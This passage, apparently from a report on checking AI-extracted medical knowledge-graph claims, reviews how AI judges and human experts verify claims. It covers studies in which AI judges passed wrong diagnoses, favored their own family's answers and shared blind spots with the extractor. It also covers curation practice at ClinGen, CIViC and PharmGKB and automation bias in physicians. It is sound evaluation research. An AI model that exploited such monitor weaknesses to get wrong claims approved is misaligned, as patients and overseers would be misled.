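An AI judge can accept a wrong answer even when it has been given the right one. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose 40 rare cases, removing more of the important clues at each stage. They then collected 142 outputs that physicians had scored very low and had four AI judges grade them. The judges' prompts included the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis.

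GPT-4o mini gave passing scores to 47.9 percent of the failures, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B to 56.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B to 88.7 percent. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, passed all 138 outputs for which it returned a valid score. Automated judges gave full marks to one output whose reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but whose final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the intestine.

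Ajmal and colleagues suggest that AI judges give high scores to outputs with fluent, well-organized explanations. All four judges were small or old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would judge. The set also contained only failures, so it can't be used to measure how often the same judges would reject a good output. A claim stored as a triple has no fluent explanation that could raise its score, which is another reason not to show the judge the extractor's reasoning.

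### Shared blind spots

If the judge model and the extractor learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes on the same sentences, and the judge will then miss those errors. Suppose an extractor produces 1,000 wrong claims and a judge catches 85 percent of errors in general. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the extractor's, 150 wrong claims remain. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the extractor on 400 of the claims, it approves all 400 and catches 85 percent of the other 600, so 490 wrong claims remain.

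*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured how models grade their own answers. Five models each answered 3,800 medical questions in German. Ten physicians shared the grading of the 19,000 answers, and nine models graded all of them. Four of the five models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. Models also favored answers from other models in their own family in five of six comparisons.

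Choosing a judge from another model family, as MedKGent did, should reduce this bias. The errors still won't be independent, because models from different companies also tend to get the same questions wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In Ghafouri's study, each of the six judges caught 84 percent of the planted errors on average. With independent mistakes, a majority vote of at least four judges would have caught about 94 percent. The majority vote caught 87 percent, and combining the six judges raised discrimination only from 0.81 to about 0.85. The best combination Philipp and colleagues found was a group of five judges with a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for the best single model.

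A different kind of check adds more. Ghafouri also wrote a program that tested each run against fixed rules, such as whether the agent had looked up the laboratory result before placing an order. The program caught 71 percent of the planted errors alone and 97 percent when combined with the majority vote. The judges caught all the wrong clinical codes, which the program missed entirely, but the program caught 70 percent of the misreported values, twice as many as the judges. A similar program could check that every drug name and number in an extracted claim appears in the source passage.

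Tests with planted errors may make judges look more independent of the extractor than they are. A program chose the errors in Ghafouri's test, whereas an extractor's real errors are readings to which a language model assigned a high probability, and another language model may do the same. A developer should therefore test a judge on real mistakes by the extractor it will check, which experts must first find.

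### Results with newer models

When grading short answers, some newer models now agree with physicians almost as well as one physician agrees with the rest. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, reached 0.327.

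The strongest judges still abstained much less often than the physicians, who could do so if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The typical physician abstained on 3 percent of the answers to the easiest questions and 14 percent of those to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option and never used it in 19,000 answers. A team that relied on these two judges' abstentions to identify uncertain cases would not have sent any to an expert.

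Results on medical terms are weaker. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 agreed with experts only 66 percent of the time when deciding whether a term matched a database entry exactly, was broader or narrower, or was unrelated. That was the lowest agreement in their comparison, and the task resembles the mapping step that causes so many extraction errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. If errors were more or less common in the altered set, that could explain part of the drop, but a checker still needs to catch altered concepts.

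The gap has therefore closed for some kinds of grading but not others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and those may do better.

### What to ask a judge

The evidence supports using a judge to compare a claim with a supplied passage. Besides the results on leaflets and speech recognition, Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge checked 13,290 individual statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89 percent of them. They generally found higher agreement on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones.

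Ghafouri's results on misreported values suggest that the question has to be narrow too. For the triple (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis), a developer could ask separately whether the source passage mentions both the drug and the condition, whether it negates or hedges the link, whether it limits the finding to certain patients, and whether it compares the drug with another. Correct answers to the last two questions will reveal that the triple omits the subgroup and comparator. A judge asked only whether the triple is correct can more easily miss these omissions.

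It is much less clear that a judge can weigh the wider evidence and decide whether a claim is true. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on clinical opinions, which call for similar judgment. Six physicians scored AI-written second opinions on difficult cases, giving each opinion 0 to 3 on several criteria. The researchers then tuned gpt-oss-120b, the judge from MEDAKA, to reproduce the scores for each criterion.

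On cases not used for tuning, the judge's average error was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion, which combines clarity, evidence, the right diagnosis and a proper degree of certainty. An error of 1.67 on a scale with four steps makes the conclusion score nearly useless. Bokov and colleagues advise checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because good agreement on facts doesn't imply good agreement on treatment or safety.

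To decide whether a claim applies to a patient, a judge would also need the patient's record, and it would have to make the kind of clinical and safety judgment that gpt-oss-120b did badly on. If the claim was about clopidogrel and the record didn't include the CYP2C19 genotype, the right verdict would be "can't tell", which the strongest judges in the German study never gave.

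## Who is qualified to check a claim, and what does the check consist of?

AI judges are best at comparing a claim with a passage, and much worse at weighing evidence or deciding what suits a patient. Several established databases therefore require a qualified person to approve a claim. The qualifications needed depend on whether the question is about the source, the wider evidence or the patient, and very few people can answer all three kinds of question.

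### The argument for mandatory verification

The case for expert verification has five premises:

1. Extraction systems produce wrong claims.
2. Some of the wrong claims would harm patients if clinicians acted on them.
3. Confidence scores, coherence checks and AI judges miss some of the harmful claims.
4. Experts catch enough of the missed claims to justify the cost of checking.
5. Someone must be answerable for a claim used in care, and software can't be.

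The conclusion is that a qualified person should verify every extracted claim before clinical use.

Test results support premises 1 and 3 well. Premise 2 rests more on reasoning about how a prescriber would act on a claim such as (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) than on counts of injured patients.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, because it depends on numbers that differ between projects. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the claims that pass the automated checks is harmful, that experts catch 80 percent of the harmful ones, and that each check takes ten minutes. Experts would then have to read 250 claims to find one harmful claim:

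1 / (0.005 × 0.8) = 250

That is about 42 hours of work. A company whose drug interaction alerts reach hundreds of hospitals should probably consider this a small amount of work, but a team building a graph for exploratory research might not. If experts caught only 20 percent of the harmful claims, they would have to check 1,000 claims, which would take 167 hours, so the workload depends heavily on how reliable the experts are.

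Premise 5 is about accountability, so it could hold even if software made fewer mistakes than people. But premise 5 alone doesn't establish that someone has to read every claim. A hospital laboratory director is responsible for thousands of blood tests without repeating them. Someone could take responsibility for an extraction system in the same way, by testing it and monitoring its errors. The case for reading each claim therefore still depends on premise 4.

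### Cost, delay and better AI

Checking the nearly 3 million triples in the final MedKGent graph at ten minutes each would take about 500,000 hours, or roughly 310 working years. The world's 100 to 200 full-time biocurators would need one and a half to three years to finish, working on nothing else.

Supporters of verification can reply that only claims that might reach a clinician need checking. A graph for one specialty may have only about 30,000 relationships, which would take three working years to check at the same pace. Choosing papers carefully also reduces the work. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 2 to 3 percent of PubMed papers are suitable for manual curation in UniProt, the protein database. The reply is reasonable, but it means developers would have to limit a clinical chatbot to searching the checked part of a larger graph.

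Checking also delays correct claims. If a paper reports a dangerous drug interaction in March and a reviewer reaches it in September, patients may take the two drugs together for six months without a warning. One remedy is to publish the claim at once and label it as unchecked. CIViC, a database of cancer variants, displays new entries as pending until an editor accepts them. But the label doesn't help if prescribing software imports the claim without it. False warnings can also do harm. The delay is therefore a better reason to check urgent safety claims first than to skip the check.

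A newer objection is that AI may check claims better than the available experts. When grading short medical answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a group of physicians almost as well as a typical physician did. If a model is already very accurate, a less accurate reviewer could make the database worse. Suppose 990 of 1,000 claims are correct and a hurried reviewer rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. The database would lose about 50 correct claims and at most 10 wrong ones.

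The best argument for having a specialist check claims is that a model working alone should be compared with a model plus a specialist who has the source open and enough time to read it. The specialist may notice a missing subgroup that several models overlooked, or admit that the evidence doesn't settle the question. This argument could fail as models improve. Accountability wouldn't then be a reason to have a specialist read the source, because a person can be answerable for a process in which a model does the reading.

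### Matching the checker to the question

A trained biocurator is usually the best person to judge whether a claim is faithful to its source. The curator has to read the full paper, know the database's vocabulary, and notice when the claim overstates a relation or omits a condition, but doesn't have to treat patients. Curation experience does help. Wood and colleagues describe a test of AI-written ontology definitions in which more experienced curators were better at finding the flaws.

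AI can prepare much of this work. Wood and colleagues also describe GOFlowLLM, which reads papers about small RNA molecules and proposes standard terms for the molecules' functions. It produced 1,826 candidate entries from 6,996 papers in under 57 hours. In a sample, curators judged the quoted evidence adequate in 93.3 percent of cases but agreed with the chosen term in only 86.7 percent, so the software sometimes found the right passage but chose the wrong term.

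Deciding whether a claim is true takes both a specialist and a methodologist, someone trained in study design and statistics. For the clopidogrel claim, a cardiologist would know when doctors prefer prasugrel, and a methodologist would ask whether a trial's combined outcome can support a claim about stent thrombosis alone. Another reason to involve someone besides the specialist is that the specialist may have published on the question or taken money from a manufacturer.

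Only someone who knows the patient can judge whether the claim applies to them. This is usually the treating clinician or a pharmacist with access to the record, who can see a past stroke, an omeprazole prescription or a missing genetic test.

The clinician at the bedside can't realistically do all three checks. Finding and weighing the other trials can take hours, and a family doctor may lack the training. Repeating every check for each patient would also be wasteful, because whether a claim is true and matches its source doesn't change from one patient to the next. If an alert appears for 10,000 patients, one team can check the source and the evidence once for all of them, but whether the claim applies must be decided for each patient.

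### ClinGen and ClinVar

ClinVar and ClinGen, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, handle claims that a genetic variant causes a disease. ClinVar is a public archive that accepts almost everything laboratories and researchers submit, and its staff don't classify variants. ClinGen, the Clinical Genome Resource, runs expert panels that classify them. It had 40 fully approved variant panels in April 2026, and 2,820 people from 76 countries served on its panels and working groups (Riggs, 2026, *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*).

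ClinVar uses gold stars to show how much review a classification has had.

| Stars | Basis of an inherited variant's classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who gave their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One submitter who gave criteria, or several who disagree |
| 0 | No criteria and evidence, or no classification |

A two-star rating in ClinVar can look more reassuring than it should. Under ClinGen's *Guidelines for Applying for Review Status in ClinVar* (2015), ClinVar doesn't review the details of a submitter's scoring rules. Two laboratories may also agree because they read the same papers. For three stars, ClinGen has to approve the panel, which must supply a membership list and explain how it manages financial conflicts of interest. Four stars also require external review before publication and a plan for updating the classifications.

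FDA's 2018 *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* describes panels whose members should come from at least three institutions and include clinicians, diagnostic laboratory staff and researchers. A panel's biocurators don't have to be experts in the gene or disease. New biocurators work beside an experienced colleague until the panel has tested their skills and recorded the result.

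A biocurator gathers the evidence and applies the panel's written rules. The panel for inherited heart muscle disease, for example, treats finding a variant in at least 15 affected patients as strong evidence, at least 6 as moderate and at least 2 as supporting. Software combines these grades into a provisional classification, which the biocurator can change. If one biocurator did the work, two experts then review it blind. The case goes to the full panel if those experts disagree or if two biocurators worked on it independently. Approval requires at least a majority vote. Without one, the panel leaves the variant unclassified or chooses the more cautious class.

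The conflict rules allow a researcher to discuss a variant from their own papers, but they shouldn't be the main judge when there is little evidence and most of it comes from their own laboratory. The same rule applies to companies. If the panel has to vote, members with a relevant conflict should abstain. ClinGen publishes the declared conflicts.

Panels review "likely pathogenic" and "uncertain" classifications every two years. If another submitter later reaches a different conclusion that would change a patient's care, the panel contacts that submitter within three months to try to resolve the disagreement.

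Each published classification comes with a written summary of the evidence, so a later reviewer can challenge a particular step in the reasoning instead of starting again. The FDA document reproduces the summary for a variant in the heart muscle gene MYH7. Researchers had found the variant in more than 20 people with a thickened heart muscle and in only 2 of 66,738 chromosomes from a European reference population. Five of the patients also had other variants that might have contributed, which counted against the claim. The panel still classified the variant as pathogenic and explained why this evidence didn't change its conclusion.

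FDA's recognition covers variants that are highly likely to cause inherited disease, so it doesn't extend to drug response. Riggs reported that in April 2026 ClinGen was still validating a method for grading links between genes and drugs.

AI's role around these databases is mostly to supply and sort evidence, and neither of the two projects described here takes over the panel's vote. Shah, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants*, describe services that provide ClinGen's data in a form AI systems can use. BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026) describes ClinVar-BERT, a language model that reads the written summaries in ClinVar and picks out uncertain variants that deserve clinical review.

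### CIViC

Volunteers do much of the reading for CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer). Curators need no particular training, but an editor must review each entry before it is accepted.

CIViC's *Becoming an Editor* sets out who is qualified to check a claim. Editors typically have a PhD or an MD, although an advanced graduate student with relevant publications can qualify. Candidates must have submitted at least ten new pieces of evidence, with five accepted, and made ten revisions to existing entries. At least two current editors and an administrator then review the application and the candidate's past work. Editors must also complete a conflict-of-interest statement.

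Curators grade each piece of evidence by the type of study behind it. CIViC's *Evidence Level* sets out a scale from A (a proven or widely accepted association) to E (an indirect inference), with clinical studies, case studies and laboratory work in between. CIViC's *Curating Evidence* tells curators to find the original study instead of citing a paper that repeats its result, and to watch for patients who appear in more than one report. MedKGent's scoring rule does not distinguish between original studies and papers that repeat their results.

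CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies*, dated December 2025, allow a curator to draft a summary with AI only after reading the paper, and the curator must then check every point in the draft against the paper. AI may also correct grammar, suggest standard terms and flag possible errors for an editor. Contributors may not let AI decide what a variant means for patients, and they need special approval to add AI-generated entries in bulk. A pipeline like MedKGent's therefore couldn't load its triples directly into CIViC.

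The policy doesn't yet require contributors to declare AI use when they submit an entry, so an editor who suspects it has to ask. Meanwhile, *CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) presents software that connects language models to the database, making it easier for AI to consult.

### PharmGKB and CPIC

The clopidogrel claim links a gene to a drug, so checking it is the job of PharmGKB and the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC), which writes prescribing guidelines for patients with known genotypes. Both are now part of ClinPGx.

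PharmGKB's curators record a single finding from a single paper in a "variant annotation" and summarize everything they have collected on a variant and a drug in a "clinical annotation," according to Huddart (2021), one of the curators. They give each summary a level of evidence and add new findings as they curate them. They also score findings numerically to compare them, but PharmGKB warns that the score for a single finding is not a judgment of the study's quality. Earlier in the process, AI tools such as PGxMine suggest papers for the curators to read.

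CPIC's expert authors then consider what a prescriber should do. CPIC (2021) grades the evidence as high, moderate or weak, and separately grades the recommendation as strong, moderate, optional or none. It also gives each gene-drug pair a level from A to D based on how much it should affect prescribing. At levels C and D, CPIC recommends no prescribing action, although the strength of the evidence can vary. A well-supported link between a gene and a drug may still not help a doctor choose a treatment, for instance if no better drug exists.

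Even after these steps, ClinPGx states that its information is not intended for medical decisions without review by a health professional. The treating clinician still has to judge whether the claim applies to the patient, but much of the work of checking the source and the evidence is already done.

### Checking the clopidogrel triple

The same division of work can be applied to (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis), extracted from the invented trial report. A full check could go like this:

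1. A biocurator opens the full paper, confirms that the journal hasn't retracted it, and finds the supporting sentence. The biocurator also confirms that the sentence reports the trial's own result.
2. The biocurator checks that the stored identifiers refer to clopidogrel and stent thrombosis, then compares the relation with the sentence. The triple omits the CYP2C19 variants and the comparison with prasugrel, so the biocurator marks it unfaithful and writes a corrected claim.
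3. A second biocurator reads the sentence and judges the original triple without seeing the first verdict. If they disagree, they discuss the passage or ask a specialist.
4. A cardiologist and a methodologist compare the corrected claim with other trials. The analysis by Kremers and colleagues supports it, but only indirectly.
5. The specialists decide how software may use the claim. They could allow an alert for stent patients with a recorded loss-of-function variant, with a warning that prasugrel is unsuitable after a stroke.
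6. The team records the decision and sets a date for the next review.

The record might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Extracted claim | (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) |
| Source | PubMed number of the trial report, with the exact sentence and its location |
| Decision | Rejected as unfaithful; subgroup and comparator missing |
| Corrected claim | In stent patients with CYP2C19 loss-of-function variants, stent thrombosis is more frequent on clopidogrel than on prasugrel |
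| Decision on the correction | Accepted as faithful; moderate evidence, partly indirect |
| Other evidence | Pooled analysis by Kremers and colleagues |
| Permitted use | Alert for stent patients with a recorded variant; check for past stroke and bleeding risk |
| Reviewers | Names and roles of two biocurators, a cardiologist and a methodologist, with any conflicts |
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Next review | By December 1, 2028, or sooner after a retraction or a major new trial |

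The database should keep the rejected triple in this record, marked so that no clinical tool can retrieve it. If the database discards the triple, the extractor may produce it again on its next run, and someone will have to recheck it. Developers can also use rejected triples to test confidence scores and AI judges.

A prescriber who later sees the alert can complete the remaining task during a consultation by confirming the genotype, checking for a past stroke or a high risk of bleeding, and deciding with the patient.

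### AI projects that used experts

Some projects have already put experts between the extractor and the finished graph. Hu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract claims from 53 guidelines on liver disease. Their format has fields for dose, frequency and strength of recommendation, so it can hold details that a plain triple omits. Liver specialists reviewed the results, which came to 28,770 relationships. Hu and colleagues write the process as:

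E_final = (E_LLM \ E_remove) ∪ E_add

In Hu and colleagues' study, the experts started with what the model extracted, removed the errors and added what was missing. But the paper doesn't report how many experts reviewed the graph, how often they agreed, or how many items they removed and added. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether they checked the graph carefully or approved it quickly.

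The order of the steps could also have hidden errors from the specialists, because software merged repeated drug recommendations before the review and kept the strongest level it found. The guidelines span 15 years. If an old one recommended a drug strongly and a newer one only weakly, the merged claim would keep the strong rating, and a reviewer would need both guidelines to notice the problem.

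Hu and colleagues tested the graph on 30 clinical questions, and two liver specialists rated the answers out of 5. A basic system that used the graph scored 4.4 for accuracy, and one that searched the plain text of the same guidelines scored 4.3. A more elaborate system that repeated its searches scored 4.8. None of the systems used an unreviewed graph, so the test didn't measure how much the expert review helped. The answers also mixed claims from the graph with the model's own medical knowledge, which the specialists hadn't checked in advance.

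*MAGR-TCM* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of 32,051 relationships built from 741 gynecological case records in traditional Chinese medicine. GPT-4 extracted the claims and Gemini checked their consistency. Three experts, each with more than ten years of experience, then reviewed all 741 structured records, corrected them and reviewed them again. The paper's account of the review doesn't give the number of corrections.

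The expert panel also selected the case records, wrote the examples that guided the extraction, set the correct answers for the test and rated the system's advice. Panel members didn't know which system had produced the advice they were rating, which reduces favoritism, but a mistaken belief they shared could go undetected at every stage.

The panel checked the claims against the theory and practice of traditional Chinese medicine. This check can show that the graph faithfully represents the records and the tradition, but not that the herbal formulas work. A case record has no comparison group, so a patient who improved might have improved without treatment. A methodologist would have asked for controlled trials before accepting a claim that a formula treats a disease.

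In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) gave up on automatically extracting rules from an 80-page World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness because neither language models nor document-reading software could reliably capture the conditions in its color-coded flowcharts. Instead, a physician with more than 15 years of practice and long experience with the guidelines wrote the rules as a graph by hand. The graph has just over 300 links, with notes where a rule was too complicated for a single link.

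The physician who curated the graph also reviewed all 432 test questions that software generated from it. Someone who has misread a flowchart will probably miss the error in a question based on that misreading. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure agreement with only one curator, and they want other clinicians to validate the graph.

The graph is used to test language models, not to treat children, so an error in it would distort a score before it could affect a patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, but some of their apparent mistakes could be errors in the graph. A second clinician could check this by working from the handbook independently, and comparing about 300 links would be a modest amount of work.

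## How reliable are the human checkers?

Expert reviewers miss wrong claims, and they often disagree about which claims are wrong. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. In experiments, physicians have accepted wrong AI advice on cases they would probably have judged correctly without it. Yet people who checked an AI model's extractions for systematic reviews made slightly fewer errors than people who extracted the data without AI.

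### Disagreement about what a text means

*Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2011) describes how hard it was to agree on the reference annotations used to test SemRep. A linguist, a computer scientist and a physician practiced on 50 sentences, and then the linguist and the computer scientist independently annotated the 500 test sentences.

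The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, treating one annotator's triples as the reference for the other's. Kappa was impractical because the annotators could choose from so many possible triples that chance agreement was close to zero. Agreement was between 0.378 and 0.475 in the practice round. In the main round, it rose from 0.415 to 0.536 with better guidelines and looser rules for what counted as the same triple. It reached 0.688 for triples that used only the concepts and relations supplied to the annotators. SemRep's main difficulty was mapping words to standard concepts.

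People agree more when they only have to judge a finished claim, but not always by much. In *Training and evaluation corpora for the extraction of causal relationships*, three curators judged whether sentences fully or partly supported a causal statement. Kappa between pairs of curators reached 0.44 to 0.86, and only after three rounds of rewriting the guidelines. *DiMB-RE*, which describes a collection of annotated papers on diet and gut bacteria, reports lower agreement on results sections than on abstracts. Doses and subgroup findings often appear in results sections.

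Many disagreements between checkers are about definitions. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators checked papers for practices such as data sharing, and an expert settled their differences. About a third of the data-sharing labels that the team audited needed correction, mostly because people had different ideas of what counted as sharing. Somebody has to rewrite the definition in such cases, because a third reviewer can't fix the problem by reading more carefully.

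Expertise can cause mistakes. Kilicoglu and colleagues note that domain experts tend to fill gaps in a text from their own knowledge. A cardiologist might approve (clopidogrel, prevents, stent thrombosis) as an extraction from the invented trial sentence because the claim is true, even though the sentence doesn't support it. To discourage this, Kilicoglu and colleagues had annotators mark the exact words that supported the subject, the relation and the object.

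### Disagreement about what the evidence shows

Laboratories that sort genetic variants into five categories, from benign to pathogenic, have measured their disagreements for years. Mitev (2026), in *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms*, cites studies in which laboratories agreed on the category for 54 to 76 percent of variants. In the study with the lowest agreement, the laboratories' classifications differed in a clinically significant way for only 11 percent of variants, so most of the disagreements would not have changed a patient's care.

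Mitev attributes most of the disagreement to laboratories using different versions of the rules, but *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* found that many discrepancies between Chinese laboratories came from misunderstanding what a type of evidence meant.

Giving curators the same evidence helps, but they still don't always agree. Biesecker's *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* describes a test of 20 variants, each classified by about 26 curators who had the same clinical data. When asked about the resulting classifications, the curators all agreed on ten variants, and one or two disagreed on each of nine others. For the last variant, 8 of 19 curators thought its population frequency was not enough evidence to call it likely benign.

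Shared rules can make checkers agree much more often. In *Adaptation of ACMG-ClinGen Technical Standards for Copy Number Variant Interpretation Concordance*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) sent 234 missing or duplicated stretches of DNA to nine laboratories. All nine agreed on 18 percent of them when they used their own methods, and on 76 percent when they used a common points system. But any mistake in the points system would affect every laboratory that uses it.

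Discussion settles many of the remaining differences. *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results* describes 54 variants on which laboratories in the US All of Us Research Program disagreed about what to report to participants. The laboratories resolved these differences through discussion and repeated reassessment, and rules written by expert panels for particular genes helped with 18 of the variants. In an earlier project, four laboratories raised their agreement from 88 to 92 percent by applying common criteria and sharing their unpublished evidence and reasoning (Harrison, 2016, *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG/AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations*).

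Once reviewers agree on definitions, there is usually one right answer to whether a claim is faithful to its source, but competent reviewers may still disagree about whether it is true because they weigh incomplete evidence differently. A panel's verdict is then the best available judgment, and later evidence can overturn it. Mitev therefore treats a single laboratory's classification as a comparison and not as the truth. If qualified laboratories disagree on 30 percent of variants, an AI system that disagrees with one of them on 30 percent isn't necessarily wrong in all those cases.

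### When the AI advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) is the most direct test of how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. The trial randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

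Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole loss in reasoning scores came from the three with altered advice, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants did so.

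The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than no advice. Some of the gap may be the other group's benefit from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

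In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the AI led them to change their minds about whether a sample was above a 25 percent threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. That rate would be higher if it counted only assessments where the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't change the rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

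There is less evidence on fatigue. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial in Pakistan, lists tiredness during long shifts as a suspected cause of automation bias, but the trial's 75-minute test couldn't measure it. A curator who approves claims all day might well become less careful in the last hour. A team could check this by comparing error rates across the day.

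Checkers are also less likely to correct an error when the correction takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that found this among 2,784 people checking annotations labeled as coming from an AI system. Many review tools probably discourage corrections in the same way, because they let checkers accept a claim with one click but make them fill in a form to reject it.

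But automation bias isn't inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. All four used domain experts doing tasks that resembled their real work, and among the nine, the bias was weaker in studies that did the same. Some of the strongest bias appeared in paid online workers with little reason to be careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't test how the physicians would respond to wrong advice.

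Experts can also distrust a machine too much. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that highly trained people, including physicians, are especially likely to override correct algorithmic advice. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. A reviewer who tends to override correct advice would remove correct claims from the database.

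### People checking AI extractions

Systematic reviewers, who pool the results of many studies, copy figures and study details from papers into tables. This resembles checking whether a claim is faithful to its source. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15 to more than 40 percent when one person extracts the data.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of data extraction within six real reviews. A version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it in one method, while people did all the work in the other. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced the data assessed 9,341 items from 63 studies.

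| | AI extraction checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the items that should have been extracted that were | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate, had about the same rate of major errors, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. The newest of the three models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so reviewers using current models would probably have fewer errors to find.

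Results from smaller studies are mostly similar. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers reached an accuracy of 0.85 with AI help and 0.80 without it. They took 83 seconds per item with help and 114 without. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted data from 107 trials of complementary medicine. Models alone were at least 95 percent accurate, and models with human help were at least 97 percent accurate. The assisted method took 14.7 minutes instead of 86.9.

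A randomized trial by Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), was less conclusive. Five reviewers summarized papers on mpox with and without summaries from OpenAI's o3. Accuracy was 100 percent in both conditions. Reviewers were 7.9 minutes faster with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. With only 20 tasks, the trial could easily have missed a difference in accuracy.

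None of these studies reports how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer caught, so a good final result could come from a careful reviewer or from a model that made few mistakes. They also don't settle whether one person with AI can replace two people. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomized trial of that question.

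The extraction results look much better than the diagnostic ones, probably because the tasks differ. A person verifying a sample size can find the number in the paper, but a radiologist given a misleading suggestion has no text that gives the right answer. The researchers in the diagnostic experiments had also deliberately made many of the suggestions wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Experts are therefore probably more reliable at checking whether a claim matches its source paper than at judging whether it is true or applies to a patient.

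### How many wrong claims get through

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 extracted claims are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. The reviewer removes 80 and lets 20 through, so 2 percent of all the claims are wrong and still pass:

0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only 45.5 percent of wrong claims, the very experienced radiologists' rate with wrong suggestions, about 55 would pass. If they caught 19.8 percent, the inexperienced readers' rate, about 80 would pass.

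Now add a second reviewer who also catches 80 percent, and remove a claim if either person rejects it. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 remaining errors, and only 4 pass. But reviewers tend to miss the same claims, such as a familiar triple that has lost its subgroup. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, m is the share of wrong claims that each reviewer misses, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

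share of all claims that are wrong and pass = p × (m² + φ × m × (1 − m))

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Wrong claims that pass, out of 1,000 claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 0.4% |
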